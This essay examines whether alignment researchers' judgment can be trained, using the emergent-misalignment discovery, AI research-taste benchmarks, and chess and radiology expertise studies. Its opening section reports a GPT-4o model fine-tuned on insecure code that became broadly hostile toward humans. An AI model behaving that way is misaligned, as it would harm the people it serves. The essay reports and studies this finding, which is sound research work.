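# Training the Judgment of AI Alignment Researchers by Making Their Mental Models Explicit

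## What research taste is and why people try to train it

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Researchers constantly make decisions they can't look up in a textbook, such as which problem to take up, which odd result to chase, and whether to believe an experiment. They call the judgment behind these decisions research taste. *Research Taste*, a one-line entry on LessWrong, the forum where a good deal of alignment work first appears, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". Some researchers think a person can train this judgment, and that writing down and criticising the picture of the world behind it speeds up the training. Others think it is talent, or a feel that nobody can put into words.

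One example of such a decision comes from late 2024, when Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, was studying how much language models can report about their own behaviour. He and his colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team asked the model to rate the security of its own code from 1 to 100, and it answered 15, a reasonable score for insecure code. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, and it answered 40.

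Two researchers could disagree about whether that number is a discovery or a glitch. One believes that a model's statements about itself are just more text, and that fine-tuning on strange code will disturb all sorts of outputs, so she makes a note and goes back to her main project. Her choice is reasonable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to detect social emotion in a dead fish, reports that common methods for explaining neural networks can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The other researcher thinks self-reports carry some information, because he has just watched models that he trained on risky gambles describe themselves as "bold", though no training example contained a word like "risk". If the 40 is accurate, he expects this model to behave badly on questions that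 have nothing to do with code, so he asks it some.

Betley's team did the second thing, though less deliberately than that makes it sound. In *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley recalls telling his colleague Anna Sztyber that the model claimed to be misaligned. She suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. They then asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some tries it gave a plainly hostile answer. Narrow training on bad code had made the model broadly malicious, a finding that became known as emergent misalignment.

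They could easily have missed it. The final wording of that question draws a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Betley thinks the team was "very lucky" and isn't sure whether they also did something right. That makes the episode harder to learn from, since a good outcome is weak evidence of good judgment.

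### Why alignment research is hard to check

Betley could test his hunch by typing another question. But much alignment research concerns systems that do not exist yet, so there is often no result to compare a judgment with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge pairs of safety research proposals by comparing their judgments with the preferences of experienced researchers. Those researchers do not fully agree with each other, even after discussing their disagreements.

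*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) compares alignment research with capabilities research, the work of making models more able. A capabilities team trains a model, runs a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. The equivalent signal for alignment would be whether a deployed model takes harmful actions that nobody intended, but nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker and safer models. Somebody then has to judge how much a proxy reveals about how a deployed model would behave. The paper calls this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment of it is systematically flawed. The paper also puts steering a body of research and dividing resources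 between directions in this category, and these decisions are research taste at the scale of a field.

Other sciences have recovered from a lot of bad research taste. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, a similar error could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake.

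This can be overstated. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Whether a fine-tuned model recommends poisoning your husband, for example, is very easy to check. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, recommends working on tasks with an objective test because, as he says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, it is "really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research". The task should be a decent stand-in for the goal that nobody can test yet, and choosing it is again a matter of taste.

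### Broad and narrow meanings of the word

In 2025, Nanda defined research taste broadly as the intuitions and reasoned judgments that guide a researcher in open-ended decisions, from choosing a problem to choosing which claim to put at the centre of the paper. It includes telling a real anomaly from noise and foreseeing that an experiment will be inconclusive. He divided taste into four components, and the insecure-code story contains an example of each.

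Intuition is the quick feeling that something is promising or is a rabbit hole, such as Betley's surprise at the low rating. The conceptual framework is a person's knowledge of how the systems work and what earlier experiments found, which helps them reason about whether to trust that feeling. In this case, it included the result about gambles and boldness. The strategic picture is a sense of which answers the field needs. A model that turns hostile after training on insecure code is a problem for anyone who fine-tunes models, so it is more interesting than one that just learns to write insecure code. Conviction is the willingness to carry on through setbacks such as the napalm refusal. Nanda warns that people usually become confident in their ideas well before their intuitions are any good, so he wants researchers to use conviction for momentum but regularly step back and doubt it.

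Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, defines taste more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he divides being a good researcher into taste and technique. Technique is a chemist's skill with pipettes and vials, and in machine learning it covers training models, programming and handling large distributed systems. Taste is picking problems and picking "good avenues to attack those problems". That second phrase includes some experimental judgment, so the difference between Olah's definition and Nanda's isn't sharp. Still, deciding how many times to repeat a question before giving up is clearly taste under Nanda's definition and doesn't fit easily under Olah's.

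The difference matters in practice because a researcher can be good at one part of taste and weak at another. The clearest evidence comes from tests of AI models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but measures only the experimental part. Models and 24 human experts were given fixed research problems, with a separate AI writing all the code, and were compared on how much computing time they needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human attempts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared study design with choice of question in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. These abilities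 may not separate in the same way in people, but a mentor who sees a student's experiments improve should not assume that the student's choice of problems has improved too.

A little evidence on people comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 newcomers to AI safety with mentors in each cohort. Applicants for summer 2026 could take an optional research-taste test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 who took it. Their scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a composite of research skills, technical execution and soft skills. The test and the composite predicted which applicants mentors would rank about equally well (0.63 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the test seems to capture something other than general competence. But applicants had already passed a cut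 on the composite, which shrinks any correlation with it, and the rankings are mentors' opinions of applicants, formed before the applicants had done the research.

Other papers define taste by what the research community does. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and uses citations as the signal. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they gather citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures whether AI models anticipate which problems and methods researchers go on to pursue, but notes that a close match does not imply better research. This caveat is important for alignment because someone who trained on signals like these could become excellent at predicting which research will be popular without getting better at making AI systems safe.

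### The proposal, in three claims

Five terms do most of the work in arguments about training taste.

A *schema* is organised knowledge in long-term memory that directs what a person notices and how they interpret it, mostly without their awareness. A *mental model* is a person's picture of how something works, which they can at least partly state and use to make predictions. The belief that "self-reports are just more text" is part of one. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge a person can use but can't fully put into words, like an experienced researcher's sense that a training curve looks wrong. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. For example, when a well-calibrated researcher gives experiments a 70% chance of working, about 70% of them work. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks a person did not practise, and it is near or far depending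 on how much those tasks differ from the practised ones.

With these terms, the proposal comes to three separate claims:

1. Research judgment rests on schemas and mental models that people learn.
2. Stating a mental model makes it possible to correct it.
3. Correcting the model improves the decisions its owner makes.

Each of these could be true while the next one is false.

Some parts of research taste are easy to put into words. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. A novice can learn that rule quickly, and a critic can say where it fails. In *Two rules for good research taste*, the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso tries to do the same with larger lessons. He describes spending years on Bayesian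 machine learning before he understood why it would never work, and concludes that theory should not run ahead of validating experiments. The point of writing such a rule down is to let others dispute it, for example by objecting that some theory tells you which experiment to run.

Other decisions are harder to treat this way. The point of the insecure-code experiment was to ask the model about its code, and Betley writes that he doesn't know why he asked it about alignment. If he had come up with a reason afterwards, a critic could have examined that reason without examining what had actually prompted the question.

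Correcting a mental model may also leave the researcher's decisions unchanged. A researcher may sincerely agree that one run proves little and still abandon their other work to pursue an exciting one. The correction may also be wrong. In a reply that Olah collected in *Research Taste Exercises*, the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy says that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Sergey Gorbunov goes further and tells junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, though he admits that this advice can be used against itself. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and were wrong don't get asked for advice.

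*The obvious reason to form inside views is to form truer beliefs* includes the argument that research aims to advance knowledge, and that this takes "a detailed inside view", an understanding of the arguments that is the researcher's own. Newcomers need this even though deferring to someone with a good record may well be the best way to hold true opinions. People also try to train taste because feedback is scarce. Olah notes that a real test of a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results that test their taste each year, which makes any way of learning more from each one attractive.

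### The view that taste is talent, or cannot be put into words

Nanda thinks people mostly learn research taste, though he grants that talent plays an important role. He wrote his definition to counter a view he considers common, that taste is a mystical and almost innate sense separating seasoned researchers from novices. *The most important skill for a research is taste !*, a post on a University of Hong Kong site, ranks taste above technical ability and says it "can't be taught directly". The post recommends curiosity and broad reading instead, so it objects more to formal lessons than to the idea that taste can be learned.

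A harder objection starts from Michael Rowe's description of taste, in *Research taste is the capacity to recognise what matters*, as recognising what matters before you can fully explain why. If he is right, a supervisor who demands reasons for every choice may push students toward problems that are easy to defend and away from ones they correctly sensed were important.

Recent work with AI models counts against the view that research taste is pure talent. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned on records of institutions' past decisions about research. In management, the only field where the study collected human benchmarks, these models judged the quality of research ideas better than a majority vote of experts. The judge model in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, which was trained on citations, also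 worked on later papers and in fields it had not seen. If a model can learn these patterns of judgment from public records, they are not exclusive to a few gifted people. However, the models learned from many labelled examples rather than from written mental models, and learning from examples is how believers in tacit knowledge say people acquire taste. The results therefore support the claim that judgment is learned, but they are not evidence that making it explicit helps.

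*Developing taste*, an essay on doctoral training, argues that supervisors already teach taste implicitly, but hardly anyone asks whether this is the most effective way. It also argues that because people do develop taste, there must be a way to teach it. That doesn't follow, because people also pick up accents without a teacher. But evidence could show whether taste can be taught. If taste is mostly talent, novices given the same practice and feedback should stay about as far apart as they started. If it is learned but tacit, practice with feedback should help, but writing down the mental model should add nothing, contrary to what the proposal assumes.

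## What practice builds: evidence from chess

Some of the best evidence that judgment rests on learned knowledge comes from chess, because psychologists can measure chess skill precisely. Competitive players have an Elo rating, a number calculated from their results against other rated players. The average is about 1500, and the standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely ratings spread) is 200. Chassy and Gobet (2011) explain in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that a player has about a 76% chance of beating someone rated one SD lower and a 92% chance against someone two SDs lower. Candidate masters are about three SDs above average, masters four, and grandmasters more than five. Researchers can therefore use this scale to measure how much an experiment reduces a strong player's performance.

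### Rebuilding a position from memory

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters found better moves than candidate masters, and did so faster, but considered about the same number of moves. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters' advantage came more from what they saw in the position than from how far they searched, and that they already had this advantage after about five seconds.

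De Groot's memory experiment tests this directly. A player looks at a position from a real game for a few seconds, then rebuilds it from memory on an empty board. The experimenter counts the pieces on the right squares. Stronger players rebuild much more of the position. De Groot worked with few players, and *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2022) mentions this among the standard criticisms of his work.

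William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 version also tested only three people: a master, a strong club player and a beginner. After looking at a real position for five seconds, the master put back about 16 pieces and the beginner about 4. When the same pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage almost disappeared. So his better memory was specific to the kind of position he had spent years looking at.

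Their explanation is called chunking theory. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, even for masters. A beginner remembers each piece as a separate item, but a master remembers *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces stored in long-term memory and recognised as one unit. A typical chunk is a castled king behind its pawns. Chase and Simon thought a chunk contained at most five or six pieces. Some chunks are also linked to information such as which moves tend to be good when that pattern is on the board, so the knowledge that helps a master remember a position also helps in choosing a move. Very rough estimates from computer simulations of the memory task put the number of chunks a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 300,000.

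Later experiments showed that chunks this small could not fully explain strong players' memory. These players can remember several boards shown briefly one after another, which should overload a memory that stores five pieces at a time. Fernand Gobet and Simon therefore proposed template theory. A chunk that a player uses often grows into a *template*, a schema with a fixed core and open slots. A player who recognises a well-known type of position already has the core in memory and only has to note the details that vary, such as where one bishop stands.

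Shuffled boards help to separate chunking and template theory from their rivals. Some psychologists explain expert memory entirely by large structures, such as a verbal summary of the whole position, or by an ability to take in the whole board at once. Shuffling destroys anything that large, so these accounts predict that experts will have no advantage. Chunking and template theory, as Gobet and Simon later worked them out in simulations, predict a small advantage, because a few familiar groups of pieces survive any shuffle by chance and experts know more groups.

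Experts do have a small advantage in recalling scrambled material from their own field. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 45 studies that compared experts with less experienced people on this task. The experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 24 studies that reported enough data, covering 903 people, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correcting for the tendency of weak results to go unpublished lowered this to 0.29. For games the correlation was 0.42 before correction, and for computer programs with their lines in random order it was 0.36. It was higher for music, at 0.69, probably because a few notes on a stave can be scrambled in only a limited number of ways.

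Theories based only on large structures can't explain these numbers, though Sala and Gobet don't deny that experts use large structures too. If research judgment is built similarly, a researcher's broad theory of how neural networks learn is only part of what they know. The rest would be a very large stock of small patterns, such as what a healthy training curve looks like, which they picked up one at a time and may never have thought about.

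Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, looked for the chunks themselves. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people of similar age and education who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. Each person saw a position on a screen for five seconds and then rebuilt it, doing this five times for each position. Chase and Simon had identified chunks by timing, treating a pause of more than about two seconds as the gap between chunks. Gong and his colleagues instead counted a group of pieces as a chunk if a person placed them consecutively on two separate attempts. On positions from real games, players and non-players differed on almost every measure of their chunks, and among the rated players, the largest chunks tended to be bigger for stronger players. The best player in the sample was rated 2166, so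 the results apply more to club players than to masters.

Chassy and Gobet class both chunks and templates as knowledge that is not available for conscious inspection, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train judgment by writing it down. A master can report that a position looks dangerous but can't list the patterns that made it look that way. But players have plenty of other knowledge that they can state, and stronger players tend to have more of it. In one questionnaire study that Chassy and Gobet cite, verbal chess knowledge accounted for 48% of the variation in players' strength, though only three of the players were masters or better. In a later online test, scores on 15 multiple-choice questions accounted for 30%. Neither result shows that being able to state the knowledge makes anyone stronger, since people who play a lot also tend to read a lot of chess books.

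### How narrow the knowledge is

Chess players specialise in openings, the first moves of the game, and each opening leads to its own typical positions later on. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested how far a player's skill extends beyond these specialities. They gave expert players of similar overall strength but different specialities positions to remember and problems to solve, some from the player's own openings and some from openings the player did not use. With positions from their own openings, players performed about as well as people one standard deviation stronger. Chassy and Gobet describe the same result as a loss of skill, with a grandmaster playing like a master when taken out of her own openings.

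Part of a specialist's knowledge is memorised. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a catalogue of known opening moves and noted when a player first departed from it. From this they estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, each useful in exactly one situation. But memorised moves can't be the full explanation, because the specialists also approached problems from their own area differently from other problems.

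One SD is a large loss when the rules, pieces and goal stay the same. Two areas of alignment research often have less in common than two chess openings. A researcher who has developed good judgment about what happens inside small language models, and then moves to designing tests for deception in large ones, may lose some of that judgment while remaining confident in it. Nobody has measured this, but the chess result makes it reasonable to expect.

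### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Knowledge gained through practice quickly guides a chess player's attention. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment by Neil Charness and colleagues, who tracked players' eyes while they looked for the best move. Within the first five glances, experts directed a larger share of their glances at the relevant pieces than intermediate players did. This guidance is useful when the knowledge fits the problem, but it can direct a player's eyes to the wrong place when it doesn't.

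Psychologists call one version of this problem the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. People who had solved five puzzles by one method mostly kept using it even when a shorter one became available. When he gave them a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not learned the habit.

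Luchins's subjects had practiced on only five puzzles. *Inflexibility of experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), tested whether the effect also occurs in people who have trained for years. Strong chess players had to find the shortest win in a position, thinking aloud and with no time limit. The position contained a smothered mate, a trick every good player knows, in which a player sacrifices the queen to force an enemy piece onto the king's escape square. The smothered mate won in five moves, but a less familiar idea won in three. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version.

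| Players | SDs above average | Number tested | Found the short win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not shown | 13% |
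| Class C | 0 | 8 | not shown | 0% |

All the experts who missed the short win found it once the familiar one was gone, so they had the knowledge they needed. Bilalić and colleagues measured how much the familiar solution hurt performance by comparing the two right-hand columns. With the familiar solution present, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, masters did about as well as Class B players, and candidate masters did no better than average players. In each case it lowered performance by about three standard deviations, a gap so large that the stronger player would normally almost never lose.

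The groups in this experiment are small (18% of the masters is two people), and the exact size of a gap can't be calculated from two groups that both score zero. A second experiment, with 36 other experts and four more ordinary problems, gives a firmer estimate. With the distraction, international masters and grandmasters together found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Without it, Class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47%, which again puts the drop in performance at about three SDs.

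Twelve other experts did not expect this result. Shown the smothered-mate problem and both solutions, they predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the short win, and one said that no master would miss it.

The effect shrank as skill rose, but in the first experiment every player, including the grandmasters, saw the familiar smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Grandmasters found it after a median of 7 seconds. The players who failed had searched for 8 or 9 seconds, so they had not given up sooner. The effect also depended on the problem. On an easier fifth problem in the second experiment, all the experts found the best move, and the effect appeared in average players instead.

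A third experiment comes closest to a research decision. Twelve specialists in one opening saw a position where a standard plan worked, then one where a bishop on a different square made the plan bad. They judged both positions correctly. In a third position the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters worked this out, but none of the other seven players did. Most of the players mentioned the right plan and then rejected it. They had learned the rule and a valid exception, and the exception stopped them from noticing that the position had changed again. An alignment researcher who remembers why a method failed on last year's models could easily make the same mistake.

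### What the players said and where they looked

The players who failed said they had looked for a better solution. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), the same psychologists recorded candidate masters' eye movements to check this. None of the players who saw the version with the smothered mate found the shorter win. They said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. All the players who saw only the version without the smothered mate found the shorter win.

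*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains this as a loop. A familiar feature activates a schema, which directs attention to whatever is relevant to it. The player then picks up more information that fits the schema and less that doesn't, which makes the first idea look even better. The paper suggests that the same loop may lie behind confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes, and behind scientists' habit of discounting results that don't suit their theories. That is a hypothesis, which eye movements on a chessboard can't establish. But the experiment does show that people can sincerely believe they are considering alternatives when they aren't. This matters for any method that asks researchers to write down their reasoning, because a researcher may honestly write "I looked for other explanations"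 after barely looking.

Players have the most trouble looking past their first idea when that idea is good. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 novices (the counts come from Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*). When the familiar move was decent but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away. Players can reject a blunder by checking it, but an adequate move passes the check, so they have no reason to keep looking for a better one.

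Research offers many adequate explanations that can keep researchers from finding better ones. A researcher who dismisses the insecure-code model's low self-rating as a glitch may be settling for a familiar and plausible answer, as the chess players did with the smothered mate. In the chess experiments, telling players to find the shortest win was not enough to free them from that idea, but moving a bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked was. A researcher can try to copy this by supposing that the favourite explanation has been ruled out and asking what else could produce the result. Whether supposing this works as well as actually moving the bishop is an open question. Even with the bishop moved, experts who had already seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds to find the short win, against 37 for experts who had not.

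### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to add something new to the judgment that some of the world's best chess players had built through years of practice. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games.

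The first job was to find something worth teaching. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and picks one. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the continuation it picked than along the ones it rejected. If $z_t^+$ is the activity at move $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the activity in a rejected one, they wanted a vector $v$ with $v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$ at every move, and among such vectors the one whose entries had the smallest total size. They called each such vector a concept. (For concepts about avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.)

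Most of these concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on positions involving that concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described those concepts at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

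One of the surviving concepts shows how strange they can be. In one position a grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, so this apparent waste of time lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The researchers tried to describe what this position has in common with others that share the concept, but admitted that their description may miss much of it.

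They therefore taught by example. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each test had four puzzles per concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

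All four players solved more puzzles after the lesson than before it. One went from 0 of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 of 16 to 7, a gain of about 6 percentage points. Their combined total rose from 13 to 24. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (the likely size of the chance error in an average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls, all in whole puzzles, can't produce this average with an ordinary standard error below about 0.3. The gain still looks bigger than chance, but by a smaller margin.

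There was also no control group, so we can't tell what caused the gain. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, despite the random split. The players may have warmed up, which would help explain the one who started at zero. Or they may have learned that the natural move is usually wrong in this experiment. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility, and reply that players of this class look for non-obvious moves anyway. A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers did run that comparison on the weaker versions of AlphaZero, and examples of the right concept helped much more than random positions did. In the human study, four exceptional players did better after a short lesson, which makes it plausible that even very advanced judgment can be trained.

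This evidence gives less support for making judgment explicit. The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts as they went, but the lesson consisted of examples, with no stated principle for anyone to criticise.

The study was also possible because chess has features that alignment research lacks. Its rules don't change, a game ends in a clear result within hours, and a serious player can play thousands. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether a new idea is good there than in science or medicine. Their grandmasters could compare each answer with that of AlphaZero, a much stronger player, a few minutes later. A newcomer choosing between two alignment projects has no similarly strong system to check the choice against, and will probably never learn how the rejected project would have turned out. AI models also keep changing, so some patterns learned on old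 ones may no longer hold.

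## What trained eyes find and miss: evidence from radiology

The chess players in these experiments knew there was a good move to find, but radiologists usually don't know whether an image contains anything to find. In that respect, their work is closer to research. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts the everyday error rate at 3 to 5% of all examinations, including those with normal images. For images that contain an abnormality, *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) puts the rate at about 33% and reports no improvement in seventy years. In most of these errors, the radiologist didn't see something that other people could later see in the image.

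### Reading an X-ray in a fifth of a second

According to several theories, radiologists read an image in two stages. They first form a *global impression* by comparing the whole image with schemas built up from thousands of earlier images. They use this impression to identify places that look wrong, then search those places in detail.

Researchers test the first stage by showing an image too briefly for the eyes to move around it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an early experiment by Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine in which radiologists saw chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds and classified about 70% of them correctly. With unlimited time, they classified nearly all of them correctly.

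Merim Bilalić, who ran many of the chess experiments, later added two refinements, turning some images upside down and testing medical students as well. Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, compared 16 radiologists, who had each examined over 10,000 X-rays, with 18 final-year medical students. Half of the images contained an abnormality. The researchers measured sensitivity as

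$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, $F$ is the share of normal images that they call abnormal, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0, however often they say "abnormal". For a person who doesn't lean towards either answer, a score of 1 means about 69% correct and a score of 1.5 means about 77%.

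The students were guessing in every condition. The radiologists beat chance even with upside-down images shown for 200 milliseconds, and averaged over all conditions, their $d'$ was about 1 higher than the students'. They did better with upright images. With 500 milliseconds, enough for another glance or two, their $d'$ rose to about 1.5 on upright images but did not improve on upside-down ones. Everyone saw the 500-millisecond images first, so practice can't explain the improvement.

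The students were already at zero, so turning the images upside down couldn't lower their scores. In a separate study of mammograms (breast X-rays), inversion lowered experienced radiologists' $d'$ by about 0.3 but made no difference to trainees. Experts therefore seem to learn, among other things, how the parts of a normal image fit together, which inversion disrupts.

In a second experiment, a small star first marked the spot where a nodule (a small round growth) might appear, and people only had to say whether there was one. The radiologists scored about 1.7, and their lead over the students shrank to about 0.6. Inversion now made no difference. The students could often recognise a nodule once they knew where to look, though this may not hold for more complicated diseases, since nodules are simple shapes. A mentor who points to a strange result and asks a student to explain it may likewise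 be doing the hardest part for them.

Radiologists can also sense that something is wrong without knowing where it is. In experiments that Wu and Wolfe review, radiologists who saw mammograms for as little as a quarter of a second judged better than chance which were abnormal, but did no better than chance at marking the suspicious spot. Their judgments were better than chance even when the image showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, or was taken three years before the cancer showed. These hunches contain information that the radiologists can't explain, much as Michael Rowe describes research taste. But we know the hunches are informative only because researchers compared them with the patients' outcomes.

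It is less certain how much the first glimpse helps the later search. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists searched a chest X-ray through a small moving window that hid everything else, with or without a quarter-second preview of the X-ray. The preview didn't help them find nodules. Bilalić and colleagues reply that the window stopped radiologists from updating their first impression as they searched. They think each glance improves the impression, which then guides the next glance. The theory that a first glimpse guides the search also fits CT scans poorly, because no single glimpse can cover a scan's many slices.

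A second theory, the *information-reduction hypothesis*, holds that experts learn what to ignore. *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents* (van Montfort, Kok and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which radiologists inspected less of each chest X-ray than radiographers, the staff who take the images. In another study, radiologists examined 26% of the lung tissue in CT scans, but the parts they examined contained 75% of the nodules. Searching this way is efficient as long as the abnormalities are where radiologists have learned to expect them.

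### The gorilla in the lung scan

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task. In the best-known demonstration, people count basketball passes in a video, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, spread over five slices. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. On average, the radiologists who missed the gorilla spent almost six seconds on the slices that contained it and about a third of a second looking at it.

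The researchers also tested 25 people with no medical training, who found fewer nodules than the radiologists did. None of them saw the gorilla. The experiment therefore shows that expertise gives little protection against this kind of miss, even with the kind of image the expert knows best, but it doesn't show that expertise makes people blinder. Wu and Wolfe's explanation is that the radiologists were searching for small, round, white things, so they directed their attention to those features, and the gorilla has none of them.

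Radiologists have objected to the gorilla study because gorillas don't occur in lungs and missing one harms nobody. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 papers, describes a more realistic test. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three missed the mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. They missed these less often than radiologists missed the gorilla, but the miss rates are still high for findings that could be cancer. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans read per week predicted who would notice these findings.

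Knowing what to look for makes a large difference. The same review mentions a study in which brain specialists read MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. In routine readings, they missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, go further and argue that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched, and one print in the last pair contained a gorilla. Half of each group got a small gorilla near the edge, and the other half got a huge one blended into the print as thicker ridges. Analysts learn to disregard ridge thickness because it changes with how hard a finger presses. Only 2 of 20 analysts saw the huge gorilla, compared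 with 9 of 20 novices, although the analysts spent about twice as long on that pair and were much better at matching prints.

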